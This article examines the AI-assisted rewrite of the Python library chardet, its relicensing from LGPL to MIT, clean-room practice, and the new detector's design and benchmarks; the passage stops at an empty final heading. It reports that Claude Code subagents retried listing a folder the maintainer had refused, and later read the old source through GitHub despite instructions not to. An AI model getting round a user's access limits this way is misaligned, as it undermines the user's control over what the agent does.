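# The chardet 7.0 rewrite: an AI-assisted reimplementation and its change of license from LGPL to MIT

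## What is chardet, and why did its license matter?

In early March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, released version 7.0.0. He had rewritten the library with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and correct its own work. The new version kept the library's name and programming interface but changed its license from the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL) to the MIT license, which places far fewer conditions on people who reuse the code. Within two days Mark Pilgrim, who created chardet in 2006 and left the public internet in 2011, objected on the project's GitHub page that the maintainers had no right to change the license.

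Chardet is a library that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses, a small task that a great many programs need done. Blanchard puts its downloads at over 130 million a month. People had been asking for a different license for more than ten years before the rewrite.

### Why software has to guess

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A character encoding is a table that maps those numbers to characters. There are many encodings because countries and companies spent decades creating their own. For example, the two bytes written C4 E3 in hexadecimal represent the single character 你 ("you") in GB2312, an encoding for Chinese. In Windows-1252, which Microsoft made for Western European languages, they represent two letters, Ä and ã. In UTF-8, which most of the web now uses, they are invalid, because C4 starts a two-byte character and E3 can't be its second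 byte. Nothing in the bytes records which encoding the writer used.

Often a label identifies the encoding, such as the header a web server sends with a page. But many pages have no label, and some have a wrong one. In the *Case Study* chapter of *Dive Into Python 3*, Pilgrim explained what a program can do in those cases. He wrote that, strictly speaking, the problem has no solution, but languages are not random. Some sequences of characters appear all the time and others never do. A program can rule out the encodings in which the bytes are illegal, then use sequence counts from a lot of ordinary text to rank the rest by how closely the result resembles real Chinese, Russian or Greek. It returns its best guess with a confidence figure, and the guess is sometimes wrong.

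### Copyleft, permissive licenses and new code

Copyright lets a program's author control who may copy and change it. With an open-source license, the author gives everyone permission in advance to do both, and these licenses differ mainly in their conditions.

The MIT license is permissive, meaning that it imposes almost no conditions. Anyone may use, change, sell or sublicense the code, as long as they keep the copyright notice and license text with it. A company can build MIT code into a closed product and keep its own changes secret.

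A copyleft license also lets anyone use and change the work, but people who pass on a modified version must do so under the same terms. The best-known one, the GNU General Public License (GPL), extends this requirement to the whole of any program that contains GPL code. The LGPL is weaker because it covers only the library and any changes to it, not the program that uses it. Even a closed commercial program may use an LGPL library, provided that its customers can get the library's source code and swap in a modified copy.

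How far copyleft reaches depends on what copyright law calls a derivative work, which is a work based on an earlier one. Publishing a derivative work requires permission from the earlier work's owner. A translated novel is the standard example, and a program translated by hand from one programming language to another is much the same. Copyright covers the way a program is written, called its protected expression, but not its ideas, methods or behavior. A programmer may therefore write new code that does what an existing program does. This is called a reimplementation, and if it takes no protected expression from the original, the original's license does not apply to it.

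Convincing a court that nobody copied the original code is difficult, so companies use a clean-room reimplementation. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team, which never sees the original code, writes the new program from that description. In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) gives the famous example of Compaq, which used this method in 1982 to clone the IBM PC's built-in start-up software, the BIOS. Willison notes that the method used to take several teams weeks or months.

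### From Mozilla to Blanchard

Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by manually porting the Mozilla browser's detector from C++ to Python. In 2011 he withdrew from the internet. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specializes in open-source licensing, recalls in *The Chardet Controversy* that his websites began returning error 410, "Gone", which means that the owner has permanently removed a page. His social media accounts also disappeared.

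Other people kept the code going. Python was then moving from version 2 to version 3, and chardet's main line still ran only on Python 2. Ian Cordasco made a separate copy that worked on Python 3 and named it charade. Blanchard merged charade back into chardet and took over the maintenance, in 2012 by his own account. He later added dozens of encodings and 38 languages. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, an article critical of the rewrite, credits Blanchard with nearly seven hundred commits (recorded changes to the code) and the next most active contributor with forty-eight. The metadata of chardet 5.2.0 still lists Pilgrim as author, with Blanchard as maintainer and the LGPL as the license.

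The origin of chardet's LGPL license is hard to trace because accounts of Mozilla's license differ. Blanchard says that chardet inherited the LGPL from Mozilla's code. Willison, citing a 2014 discussion on chardet's issue tracker, says that code was available under the Mozilla Public License, or MPL, a weak copyleft license that applies file by file. Both are probably right. The C++ library uchardet descends from the same detector and still carries copyright notices from Netscape, the company that started Mozilla, the earliest dated 1998. Debian, a Linux distribution, has volunteer packagers who list uchardet's license as MPL 1.1, GPL 2 or later, or LGPL 2.1 or later, at the recipient's choice. The main text in uchardet's *COPYING* file is the MPL, and a maintainer added the GPL and LGPL texts only in 2016, after a user reported that they were missing. Someone looking at code licensed this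 way could easily notice only one of the three licenses.

If Pilgrim received the detector on the same terms, he could release the port under any of Mozilla's three licenses. The LGPL was a natural choice because the GNU project wrote it with libraries in mind. He could not have chosen the MIT license, because all three of Mozilla's options are copyleft and a hand translation of the C++ code is a derivative work of it.

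### The trouble with requests

The LGPL is not much of a burden for a programmer who only wants to call chardet. It became one because of requests, a library that Python programs use to fetch things over the web and that by 2015 was the most downloaded Python package ever. For years, requests used chardet to guess the encoding of a server's reply when the reply didn't specify one. Anyone who installed requests therefore also got chardet, and developers who had never heard of chardet could find that their project depended on LGPL code.

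This mattered most at the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind a large family of open-source projects. The *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* sorts third-party licenses into three groups. Apache products may include software under Category A licenses, such as the MIT license. They may include software under Category B licenses, such as the MPL, on certain conditions, chiefly that the project ships only the compiled form and labels it clearly. They may not include software under Category X licenses. Every version of the LGPL is in Category X, listed among licenses that place "restrictions on larger works". An Apache project may still use a Category X library for an optional feature. The foundation counts a feature as optional if the product works well enough without it.

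The policy is stricter than the LGPL, which lets a program under the Apache license use chardet freely. Apache wants anyone who takes one of its products to face no significant conditions beyond those of the Apache license. Many companies have similar rules, and the blogger eordano points out in *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software* that even mild copyleft causes friction wherever an organization bans the whole GPL family.

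Since requests could not run without chardet, no Apache project that needed requests could call chardet optional. Someone asked the foundation's legal committee whether an Apache project could depend on chardet unconditionally. In the meantime, Apache Liminal's *DISCLAIMER WIP* warned that building the software pulled in chardet 4.0.0 under the LGPL. Apache Allura's developers removed the dependency using what a ticket, *Upgrade requests. and more* (2021), calls "some crazy hacks".

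The lasting fix came in 2021, when the maintainers of requests accepted a change that Apache developers had written and tested. It replaced chardet with charset-normalizer, a newer detector under the MIT license. The accompanying note, *Switch LGPL'd chardet for MIT licensed charset_normalizer*, says that chardet was fine for requests itself. The problem was for projects that wanted to pack requests and everything it needs into a single executable file, as the makers of docker-compose did. If the file included an LGPL library, it was unclear whether the whole file had to be under the LGPL too. After the change, requests still used chardet if a user already had it installed, and Python 2 users still got chardet by default.

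chardet lost its place in one of the most widely used Python packages because of its license. The developer who wrote that note didn't complain about how well chardet worked. In the developer's tests, which were admittedly incomplete, the two detectors gave the same answer every time.

### The standard library

The other goal was to add chardet to the Python standard library, the set of modules that comes with every copy of Python. People had discussed this since at least 2008, and the early doubts were technical. In a mailing-list discussion that April, Terry Reedy (2008), in *Encoding detection in the standard library?*, argued that there was no correct algorithm, only competing rules of thumb, and that Python should wait until one of them had clearly won. In a later thread, *requests in the stdlib?* (2013), one developer supported adding the requests library, but only if it stopped bundling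 its own copies of chardet and one other library.

Kenneth Reitz, the creator of requests, raised the matter at a meeting of Python's core developers in April 2015. In the slides, *Python, Requests, & The Standard Library*, Reitz (2015) called chardet "an excellent candidate" for inclusion. Edge (2015) reports in *Adding Requests to the standard library* that Reitz thought chardet would be worth adding whether or not requests was added. The developers at the meeting were content to leave requests out, for reasons unrelated to licenses. Web standards move quickly, and the project had once released a security fix in 12 hours, which Python's own release schedule would never allow. That argument barely applies to chardet, whose major releases have usually come years apart.

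Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, then asked Blanchard on Twitter about chardet's dependencies and the stability of its interface. Blanchard says the effort failed because of the LGPL. That claim rests mostly on his word, because he later deleted his Twitter account and only half of the exchange survives. But it fits the rules for the standard library, which ships with every Python installation, including those inside closed commercial products. Meeker quotes guidance in which the Python Software Foundation asks contributors to offer their code under one of two permissive licenses, the Academic Free License 2.1 or the Apache License 2.0. (The MIT license is not one of the two, but Meeker doubts that it would cause any difficulty.) Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, adds that the LGPL had also kept some other modules out of the standard library because they used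 chardet.

### Why Blanchard could not just change it

Blanchard first publicly raised changing the license in 2014, but by 2021 he had given up. In a comment that year, which Corbet quotes, he wrote that "we don't really have a way to relicense it" because chardet's underlying code was LGPL. He added that he would if he could.

Relicensing an open-source project is difficult because contributors keep the copyright in what they wrote unless they sign it away. Contributors to chardet had given everyone, including Blanchard, permission to use their code under the LGPL, and nobody can pass on broader permission than they received. A maintainer controls what goes into the next release but does not acquire anyone's copyright by running the project. Changing the license therefore normally requires permission from every person whose code is still in the project. The blog post *Relicensing with AI-assisted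 rewrite* (2026) calls this nearly impossible for an old project. Some projects avoid the problem by having contributors agree in advance to allow a later change.

Getting permission to relicense chardet looked difficult. Debian's packagers list Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim, Cordasco and Blanchard as copyright holders. AOL had long since absorbed Netscape, and Pilgrim was not answering anyone. Blanchard could license his own contributions however he liked, but they were built on the older code. Even in version 6.0.0, released twenty years after the first, he could still trace 1,207 lines to Pilgrim. Pilgrim's permission would not have been enough either, because his port was derived from Netscape's code and he could not put it under the MIT license without the consent of whoever now owned that code.

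One way to change the license without anyone's consent was to write a new detector that contained none of the other contributors' protected expression. Blanchard, who maintains chardet outside his full-time job, estimated that this would have taken him at least months alone, but with Claude it took five days.

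## How was version 7.0.0 written, and what did the AI see of the old code?

Blanchard began the rewrite on 25 February 2026, three days after he released chardet 6.0.0. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) and Meeker both date version 7.0.0 to 2 March. Some accounts give a later date. Willison, for example, wrote on 5 March that the release had come out two days before, on 3 March. A more recent edition of the *Changelog* credits the release to "Dan Blanchard via Claude". According to a note at the top, this label marks work done with Claude Code, where Blanchard directed the design, reviewed the output and takes responsibility for the result.

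Nearly everything known about those five days comes from Blanchard. He first described the process in a reply to Pilgrim on GitHub in early March. Later he published a much longer blog post, "Everything Claude Saw", and the unredacted transcripts of all his sessions with Claude. The reply and the blog post differ on how much of the old code Claude read.

### From a list on a phone to a release

Blanchard was motivated by speed as well as the license. Version 6.0.0 was far more accurate than 5.2.0 but ran at a fifth of its speed. The old design used a separate component, called a prober, for each encoding or language, so every language he added meant more probers processing every byte of the text. He had concluded that any further gain in accuracy would make the library even slower.

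Blanchard used Claude partly for speed and partly for what he calls "optics". After more than ten years of maintaining chardet, he remembered the old implementation, and he knew that people would doubt the independence of any code he typed himself. If Claude wrote the code from his specifications, the details would not come from his own habits. Blanchard concedes that this did not make the result legally clean, because Claude had learned from the old code too.

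He typed the requirements on his phone. There were thirteen:

- The new library had to keep the public programming interface and the name chardet, because he meant it to replace the old one.
- It could not be based on any GPL or LGPL code.
- It had to be accurate on the test data, fast and sparing with memory, and it had to use several processor cores efficiently.
- It had to run on both CPython, the standard version of Python, and PyPy, a faster alternative, without needing any other package.
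- Any statistical models had to come from data available through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and the training code had to keep local copies so that he could retrain often.
- He wanted a clean, modern design and frequent benchmarks.
- Language detection was welcome if it came easily.
- The code could not contain masses of large dictionaries, which Python 3.12 took a very long time to import.

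All but the last item mainly describe what the library should do and how well. The last describes something to avoid when writing the program. He later dropped the multi-core requirement because the new detector was so fast on one core that dividing the work saved no time.

Blanchard turned the list into a design using superpowers, a set of add-on instructions for Claude Code that includes a brainstorming routine. This produced a design document that set out the architecture, followed by a detailed plan dated 25 February. Willison, who read the plan in the project's public repository, describes it as covering the rewrite stage by stage, with the tests before the code that had to pass them. Claude wrote the code, and Blanchard says he reviewed and tested every piece and had Claude revise it.

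According to Blanchard, the entire detection engine was in the repository by the end of the first day of work. On 26 February he had Claude compare the new library's performance with that of older versions, and on 27 February the two worked on compatibility with programs written for version 6.

### How close was it to a clean room?

Blanchard says he based the process on a clean room, but that it was "an approximation, not the real thing". He wrote the specification and Claude wrote the code, starting from an empty repository. He told Claude not to use LGPL or GPL source code or look at the existing chardet code.

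He also kept Claude Code's normal requirement to ask permission before running a command, except for commands to git, the program that records a project's history. But git can also download other people's repositories, so Claude could have fetched the old code without a request appearing on his screen. There is no sign in his log that it did.

In a clean room as Meeker describes it, the person who writes the specification is supposed to know the original, so Blanchard's long experience of chardet would not have been a problem in itself. But he also reviewed and revised every piece of the new code, which in a clean room is done only by people who have never seen the old code. Claude didn't meet that condition either, because its training data included chardet and Blanchard gave it some of the old files during the work.

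Meeker nonetheless thinks an AI can help by standing between the person who writes the specification and the person who develops the new code, and the chardet rewrite was one of the more conscientious efforts of its kind that Meeker had seen. That praise seems fair given how much Blanchard documented, but the arrangement stopped keeping out the old code within three days.

### What Claude read

The main evidence is an access log that Blanchard compiled from the transcripts. It covers what entered Claude's context, the text the model can use as it writes. The first entry is from 25 February. During the brainstorming, Claude had started a subagent, a second instance of the model that handles part of a task and reports back. The subagent tried to list every file in Blanchard's local copy of the old chardet repository. Blanchard refused permission and interrupted it, then refused again when it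 tried to list the same folder with a different command. The empty repository was in a folder next to the old one, so he moved it elsewhere on his disk, and the attempts stopped.

Later that day, Blanchard himself told Claude to fetch *charsets.py* from the old code. The file grouped encodings into "encoding eras" by the kind of system that used them, such as the modern web or old mainframes. Version 6.0.0 had introduced these eras, and Blanchard wanted the new version to group encodings the same way. Claude used the file in two sessions. Blanchard wrote it for 6.0.0 and made all nine recorded changes to it. Claude could not have known it from training, because the latest version available when Anthropic trained the model was 5.2.0.

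In another session on 25 February, Blanchard pointed Claude to two files that he had used to prepare training data for chardet's statistical models. He told Claude that he had written all of *create_language_model.py* and was "comfortable with you looking at it for inspiration". The other file, *languages.py*, records the encodings that people have used for each language. He told Claude to use its data but not to copy its code, because chardet was under the LGPL. He had made all 31 changes to the first file and 14 of the 17 to the second. He says the other three corrected typos and type annotations.

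Claude carried some of this material over into the new library's training code: the list of which encodings go with which languages, rules for breaking up Vietnamese characters, and a table of substitutes for characters that an old encoding lacks. The pairs of characters in that table are the same in both versions. Blanchard regards them as facts. He says, for example, that a straight quotation mark is the only correct substitute for a curly opening one. That is slightly too strong, since a programmer could also leave the character out, but most people would choose the straight mark. He also says that the code around the table has an entirely different structure.

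On 26 February he asked Claude to extend a benchmarking script to run chardet 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 alongside the new version. He did not mention the source code. To call the old versions correctly, Claude read *\_\_init\_\_.py* from each and noted the names, types and default values of the parameters. It found, for example, that 5.2.0 had no option for choosing an encoding era.

### The reading of universaldetector.py

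The most serious exposure came on 27 February. Blanchard wanted the new version to accept four parameters that programs written for 6.0.0 might still use. He had not told Claude to consult the old source, but its subagents looked up how the parameters behaved. One read the published documentation. The subagents also read all of *\_\_init\_\_.py* and *universaldetector.py* from version 6.0.0 through a tool that connects Claude to GitHub. Blanchard had blocked the copy on his own disk, but the same code was public on the internet.

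The 567-line *universaldetector.py* runs the rest of the old library. It decides which probers to start, checks whether a file begins with a signature that identifies its encoding, and compares the probers' confidence to choose an answer. Blanchard acknowledges that these patterns came from Mozilla and that Claude had the whole file in its context while generating code, which he calls "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid".

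He offers several points in mitigation, and the strongest is the timing. The detection engine had already been in the repository for two days when Claude read the old file, so Claude cannot have based that version of the engine on it. This argument does not apply to the compatibility code, which Claude wrote in the same session in which it read the old file.

Blanchard's point about authorship is weaker. He attributes 510 of the 567 lines to himself, 32 to Pilgrim and 25 to other contributors, using `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line. If a maintainer renames a variable in a line that Pilgrim wrote, the line is counted as the maintainer's, and chardet 3.0.0 had changed naming conventions across the library. The 510 lines are therefore those Blanchard was the last to change, not necessarily those he first wrote.

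Blanchard also notes that the compatibility code had bugs that took weeks to fix. On 11 March, version 7.1.0 fixed one that had broken programs importing the detector from its old location, *chardet.universaldetector*. The bugs suggest that Claude had not simply reproduced the old file, but they are weak evidence, because a programmer can copy part of a file and still make mistakes with the rest.

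The subagents took mostly small details from the two files: the minimum confidence for an answer (0.20), the names of public attributes and functions, and the default behavior of an option that replaces the names of older encodings with those of newer ones. They also extracted the table that option uses, which pairs, for instance, plain ASCII with Windows-1252.

The new library contains an apparently identical table, and Blanchard's own log shows that Claude had access to the old entries. Elsewhere in the post, he explains the resemblance by saying that a programmer would arrive at such pairs independently from the Unicode specification. He may be right, but this matters less because the *Changelog* credits him with adding that option in 2022, and he can license his own work as he likes.

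### What Claude did not open

Blanchard lists the old files that never entered Claude's context. They include all the probers for individual encodings and groups of encodings, the state machines that check whether a byte sequence is legal, and the character frequency tables for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They also include the statistical language model files, although Claude did search those for encoding names. That search is missing from the log itself.

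He concludes from this that the model never saw any of the "core detection code". That is right for the files that analyze the text, but harder to accept for *universaldetector.py*, which chooses the final answer.

Claude also learned about the old library without opening its source. It read the published documentation, and it ran old versions in isolated environments and observed their output, which is a normal way to find out what a program does. It also read bug reports on GitHub, which Blanchard says contained error traces and file names but no source code. Python's error traces usually quote the line of code that failed and the lines that led to it, so Claude may have seen a few lines of the old source this way, though probably too few to matter.

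In the summary at the top of his post, Blanchard writes that subagents read old source code "in three sessions" despite his instructions, but his log shows five sessions in which Claude read old source: two with *charsets.py*, one with the training files, one with the function signatures and one with *universaldetector.py*. Including the session with the blocked attempts would make six. He may have reached three by counting *charsets.py* once and leaving out the signatures.

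The summary is also misleading about who was responsible. In three of the five sessions, Claude read the files because Blanchard told it to. In a fourth, it looked up the signatures for a task he had given it. The session on 27 February was the only one in which subagents went to the old source for something he had not expected, and by then he had already made several exceptions to his own rule.

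### What Claude already knew

Starting from an empty repository does not remove what a model learned in training. Blanchard considers this a smaller risk than having the old code in the model's context. He argues that a model can't reliably reconstruct a file's exact text from training, because the file is blended with millions of others. Verbatim copying is much easier when the text is in the context.

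He tested how much Claude remembered by asking it to describe chardet's architecture in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. The answer, which he published as *chardet architecture regurgitation*, is long and mostly correct. Claude described how the old detector first looks for a signature at the start of the file, then checks what kinds of bytes the text contains, starts the appropriate probers, and returns the most confident result if its confidence is above about 0.2.

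Claude also described the state machines. Each uses two tables. The first sorts the 256 possible bytes into a few classes, and the second gives the machine's next state for each combination of current state and class. Claude followed C4 E3, the two bytes of 你 in GB2312, through several of the machines. The UTF-8 machine reports an error at the second byte, while the GB2312 machine accepts the pair. GB2312 therefore remains possible, and the detector then checks whether the text's characters are common in Chinese.

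Blanchard compared the answer with version 5.2.0 and found mistakes. Claude got the hierarchy of probers wrong, left out three of them (for Mac Roman and two Korean encodings), and gave the wrong formula for confidence in UTF-8. It also invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for the intermediate states of the old state machines, which have three named states and use only numbers for the intermediate ones.

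Claude made a more basic error, which Blanchard does not mention, about the state called ITS_ME. According to Claude, a machine enters this state whenever it completes a valid character. According to the old code's documentation, in a copy indexed by Mozilla's code search site, Searchfox, the state means that the machine has found bytes that could not occur in any other encoding, and detection ends at once with a positive answer. With Claude's version of the GB2312 table, the old detector would have identified the text as Chinese at the first English letter.

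These errors persuaded Blanchard that Claude's memory was "not a reliable copy of the source code", but he had asked for a description rather than the code. On 12 March the GitHub user yannleretaille asked for the code itself and published the conversation as *2026-03-12 Opus 4.6* (yannleretaille, 2026). The conversation was with Claude Opus 4.6, the model Blanchard mentions in connection with his own test, again without tools or web access. The user asked what chardet was, how it worked and which file contained the class MultiByteCharSetProber, and then requested the full code of that class.

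The model wrote out what it presented as the complete file. The file began with an LGPL notice that listed Netscape as the initial developer and Pilgrim and Blanchard as contributors. The model wrote that it had reproduced the file from its training data and was confident that it was "highly accurate", apart from possible small differences. yannleretaille did not publish a comparison with the original, so the conversation contains only the model's own estimate of the file's accuracy.

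The model also did better in this conversation on several points it had got wrong for Blanchard. It listed both Korean probers it had left out before and used ITS_ME correctly. It still made things up, including a "UTF1252Prober", apparently a garbled version of the real UTF1632Prober. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the gaps Blanchard found in one answer don't establish how much of the code Claude could reproduce.

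This makes his list of unopened files less reassuring. The class that yannleretaille asked for is in *mbcharsetprober.py*, which is on that list. Claude never had the file in its context during the rewrite, yet the same model could write out something at least closely resembling it. Yannleretaille asked for the old code, whereas Blanchard had told Claude not to use it. Blanchard says research on memorization suggests such instructions make reproduction less likely but don't rule it out. The only way to find out whether Claude reproduced old code from memory is to examine the new code, because a log of opened files doesn't record that.

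### The first account and the later one

In his reply to Pilgrim in early March, Blanchard acknowledged his own knowledge of chardet and wrote that the strict separation of a clean room "did not exist here". In a passage that Corbet quotes, he also wrote that he had not written the code by hand. He said he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree" and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.

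Blanchard's reply would have led readers to conclude that Claude wrote the new library without seeing the old source. But Claude had already read old source files in five sessions, in three of them at his request. Most of the reply is accurate if read narrowly. The repository was empty, Blanchard gave the instruction, and Claude never gained access to the copy of chardet on his disk, which may be the copy he had in mind.

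There is little sign that Blanchard meant to hide this. The plan in the public repository mentioned *charsets.py*, and Willison discovered from it on 5 March that Claude had consulted the file. Blanchard himself published the transcripts that contradict the first account. In the later post he admits that he should have set up stricter guardrails, and says he didn't because he was concentrating on the rewrite and hadn't expected subagents to look for the old code.

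By the time Blanchard corrected his account, much of the argument had already taken place. Corbet's article of 5 March quoted the first account, and the only contrary evidence it gave was Willison's discovery, which it described as Claude reading the old source "at one point". ShiftMag's critique also drew on what Blanchard had written in the GitHub discussion. Armin Ronacher, a prominent Python developer whom Willison quotes, responded to the case by asking what happens to software when people can reimplement it "from test suites alone", but Claude had much more than the test suite. Blanchard's critics had missed some of their best evidence, and his defenders were relying on a separation from the old code that he had not maintained.

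## How does the new detector work compared with the old one?

Both designs rule out impossible encodings and rank the rest, as Pilgrim described. The old detector runs many small detectors at once and takes the most confident answer, while the new one puts the text through a fixed series of tests, each of which either identifies the encoding or shortens the list of candidates for the next test. This difference explains most of the gain in speed. It also matters for the license, because courts may compare the structure of two programs as well as their wording.

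### Probers in parallel

chardet's *How it works*, the guide to version 6.0.0, begins with a class called UniversalDetector. This first looks for a byte order mark (BOM), a short signature at the start of some Unicode files. It then looks for the patterns of zero bytes typical of UTF-16 and UTF-32, and for the escape sequences that some older East Asian encodings use to switch character sets. If none of these gives an answer and the text contains non-ASCII bytes, two group probers take over. One manages eight probers, for UTF-8 and the multi-byte encodings of Chinese, Japanese and Korean (CJK). The other manages hundreds, one for each combination of a single-byte encoding and a language, such as Windows-1252 with French.

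Each prober keeps its own state and updates its confidence as more text arrives. A multi-byte prober uses a state machine to check that the bytes are legal and a frequency table to check that the characters are common. A single-byte prober looks at pairs of neighboring characters. In 5.2.0, according to Blanchard, it ranked characters by frequency and used a 64-by-64 table to put each pair into one of four classes, from very unlikely to very likely.

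Claude wrote Blanchard's published walk-through of the bytes C4 E3 from memory, but Debian's copy of Pilgrim's port, from the 3.x series, has the real tables. In the GB2312 table, both bytes belong to class 6, not class 4 as Claude wrote. C4 moves the machine from its START state to state 3, where it needs another byte, and E3 returns it to START, which means it has read a complete, legal character. The UTF-8 machine goes from START to state 12 at C4 and reports an error at E3. The Shift_JIS machine accepts C4 as a complete character, the half-width katakana ﾄ, then reads E3 as the first byte of a two-byte character and needs a second byte.

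Claude therefore correctly identified which of the three encodings survive, but made mistakes in some of the steps. The tables also accept C4 E3 as Big5, EUC-JP and EUC-KR. Checking for illegal bytes eliminates UTF-8 but leaves Chinese, Japanese and Korean possible, so the detector has to use the frequency tables to choose among them.

### Twelve stages in sequence

chardet's changelog lists twelve stages for version 7.0.0:

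1. Look for a BOM.
2. Look for UTF-16 or UTF-32 without a BOM.
3. Look for escape sequences.
4. Check whether the data is binary, such as an image, and not text at all.
5. Look for a declared encoding, such as the charset tag in a web page.
6. Check whether every byte is ASCII.
7. Check whether the text is valid UTF-8.
8. Remove every encoding in which the text is illegal.
9. Remove CJK encodings if the text has too little multi-byte structure.
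10. Measure how well the text fits the structure of each remaining CJK encoding.
11. Compare the text's byte pairs with statistical models.
12. Correct the ranking of encodings that are easy to confuse.

Any of the first seven stages can end detection. The stages are plain functions that keep no running confidence between pieces of text.

The first three checks are the same as in 6.0.0, in the same order. Comments in *orchestrator.py* (2026), the module that runs the stages, give practical reasons for most of this overlap, which could otherwise look carried over from the old code. If a test for binary data ran first, it would wrongly reject UTF-16 text, which is full of zero bytes, and text containing the escape character, which is a control character.

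Stage 8 replaces most of what the state machines did. Chardet decodes the text with Python's built-in decoder for each of these encodings and drops any encoding that produces an error. Stage 9 is necessary because the bytes of accented Western text can also be valid in a Chinese or Japanese encoding. In the source as of May 2026, a CJK encoding stays in only if the text has at least two non-ASCII bytes, at least 35% of those bytes belong to valid multi-byte characters, and at least 5% of the lead bytes (the first bytes of multi-byte characters) begin a valid character. If the text has 16 or more non-ASCII bytes, it must also contain at least four different lead bytes.

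The bytes C4 E3 fail the UTF-8 check at stage 7. Version 7.0.0 removes Shift_JIS at stage 8 because the text would end halfway through a character, which Python's strict decoder treats as an error. The old machine would wait for the next byte. Python decodes the bytes as 你 in GB18030, which passes the tests at stage 9. GB18030 is a later and larger version of GB2312, and chardet now reports it for such text.

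That helps here, but it was a bug. It also ruled out the correct encoding for any Chinese text that stopped halfway through a character. chardet's later changelog gives the example of a 184-byte Chinese sample that the library identified as GB18030. With one byte fewer, the library identified it as Windows-1256, an encoding for Arabic. Since version 7.5.0, in August 2026, an unfinished last character no longer counts against an encoding. By the thresholds in the May source, Shift_JIS would now fail at stage 9 instead, because its only lead byte does not begin a complete character.

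### Scoring byte pairs

Two bytes provide very little evidence of the encoding. Adding 好 makes 你好 ("hello"), which is C4 E3 BA C3 in GB2312. Shift_JIS is possible again, because these bytes can be read as a katakana, a two-byte character and another katakana. EUC-KR, an encoding for Korean, is also possible, so the detector uses its statistical models to choose among the three.

The new detector counts pairs of neighboring bytes. Here there are three: C4 E3, E3 BA and BA C3. For each combination of language and encoding, chardet has a model, a table that gives each of the 65,536 possible pairs a weight from 0 to 255. Common pairs have higher weights. The score is the cosine similarity between the text and the model:

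score = Σ xᵢmᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the number of times pair i occurs in the text, multiplied by a measure of its importance, and mᵢ is its weight in the model. The score is 1 if the text and the model contain the same pairs in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. Dividing by the two square roots stops long texts from scoring higher just because they contain more pairs.

For example, suppose a Chinese model gives the three pairs the weights 6, 2 and 3, a Korean model gives them 2, 3 and 6, and neither model contains any other pairs. Each pair occurs once in the text. If all three pairs count equally, both models score (6 + 2 + 3) / (√3 × 7), or 0.91, and the detector can't choose between them.

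Inverse document frequency (IDF) breaks such ties by giving more importance to pairs that occur in few models. The usual formula is log(N/n), where N is the number of models and n is the number that contain the pair. If C4 E3 occurs in 4 of 64 models and the other two pairs occur in 16 each, base-2 logarithms give them importances of 4, 2 and 2. The Chinese model now scores 34 / (√24 × 7), or 0.99, and the Korean one 26 / (√24 × 7), or 0.76.

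Real scores are much lower because a real model includes many pairs that a short text does not contain. In an example from *chardet 7.7.0* (Blanchard, 2026), the top answer for a French sentence has a confidence of only 0.31. The May source also raises the score of a CJK encoding when its multi-byte characters account for at least 95% of the non-ASCII bytes. For 你好, this doubles the scores of GB18030 and EUC-KR but not of Shift_JIS, in which only two of the four bytes form a two-byte character.

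Version 7.0.0 seems not to have used IDF, although Blanchard says it did in his comparison of the designs. In chardet's source from mid-March, a pair with a non-ASCII byte counts eight times as much as other pairs, and IDF first appears in the changelog under 7.4.0, dated 26 March. In the same column of his table, Blanchard lists the recognition of binary formats by their signatures, which was added in 7.3.0 and is now a thirteenth stage. He was therefore describing a slightly later version than the one he first released under the MIT license, though the main contrast with 6.0.0 still holds.

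The new detector is also faster largely because it uses pair counts. In the old design, every single-byte prober processes the whole text. The new detector counts the pairs once and then compares the totals with each model. With 16,000 bytes, 350 models and 1,000 different pairs, the old method would take 5.6 million steps and the new one about 366,000. Although Blanchard dropped multicore detection, a program can still run several detections at once in separate threads.

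### Why the benchmark figures conflict

Version 7.0.0 was 96.8% accurate, 2.3 percentage points better than 6.0.0, according to its changelog. That puts 6.0.0 at 94.5%, but the figure in Blanchard's post is 88%. Both figures are valid, but they come from different sets of test files.

The 94.5% comes from the first edition of chardet's *Performance*, which used 2,179 files. By the release of version 7.1.0 on 11 March, the project had enlarged the set to 2,510 files, and 6.0.0 scored 88.2% in that edition. The post's figures match the edition for version 7.4.0, which used 2,517 files. For a more recent edition, the project retested the old releases on 3,121 files, and 6.0.0's score fell to 84.5%.

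In the table below, the figures for the smallest set are from 7.0.0, and those for the larger sets are from 7.0.1, released two days later. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | 5.2.0 | 6.0.0 | 7.0.0 or 7.0.1 | 7.7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2,179 files | – | 94.5% | 96.8% | – |
| Accuracy, 2,517 files | 65.4% | 88.2% | 98.1% | – |
| Accuracy, 3,121 files | 63.4% | 84.5% | 95.9% | 99.7% (3,138 files) |
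| Files per second, recent tests | 66 | 10 | 692 | 3,125 |
| Encodings | – | 84 | 99 | 99 |
| Lines of Python, without generated tables | 8,700 | 10,600 | 4,000 | – |
| Lines of generated tables | 32,600 | 282,800 | none | – |

The latest version is 7.7.0, from 18 October 2026. The new line counts are smaller partly because chardet now stores its statistical models in a binary file, so Blanchard's comparison of 293,000 lines with 4,000 exaggerates the difference. Without the generated tables, the code shrank by a little over 60%.

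Most of the original speedup came from the new design. On the first test set, version 7.0.0 processed 336 files a second as ordinary Python and 494 when compiled to machine code, compared with 12 for version 6.0.0. Compilation makes a bigger difference in 7.7.0, which processes 771 files a second without it.

Blanchard's requirements for memory and import time took longer to meet. In the first tests, memory use peaked at 22.5 MiB for 7.0.0, compared with 16.4 MiB for 6.0.0. The compiled version of a late release candidate took 2.5 to 2.9 seconds to import. By 7.4.0, importing the library and detecting the first text took about 13 milliseconds.

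### How far to trust the accuracy figures

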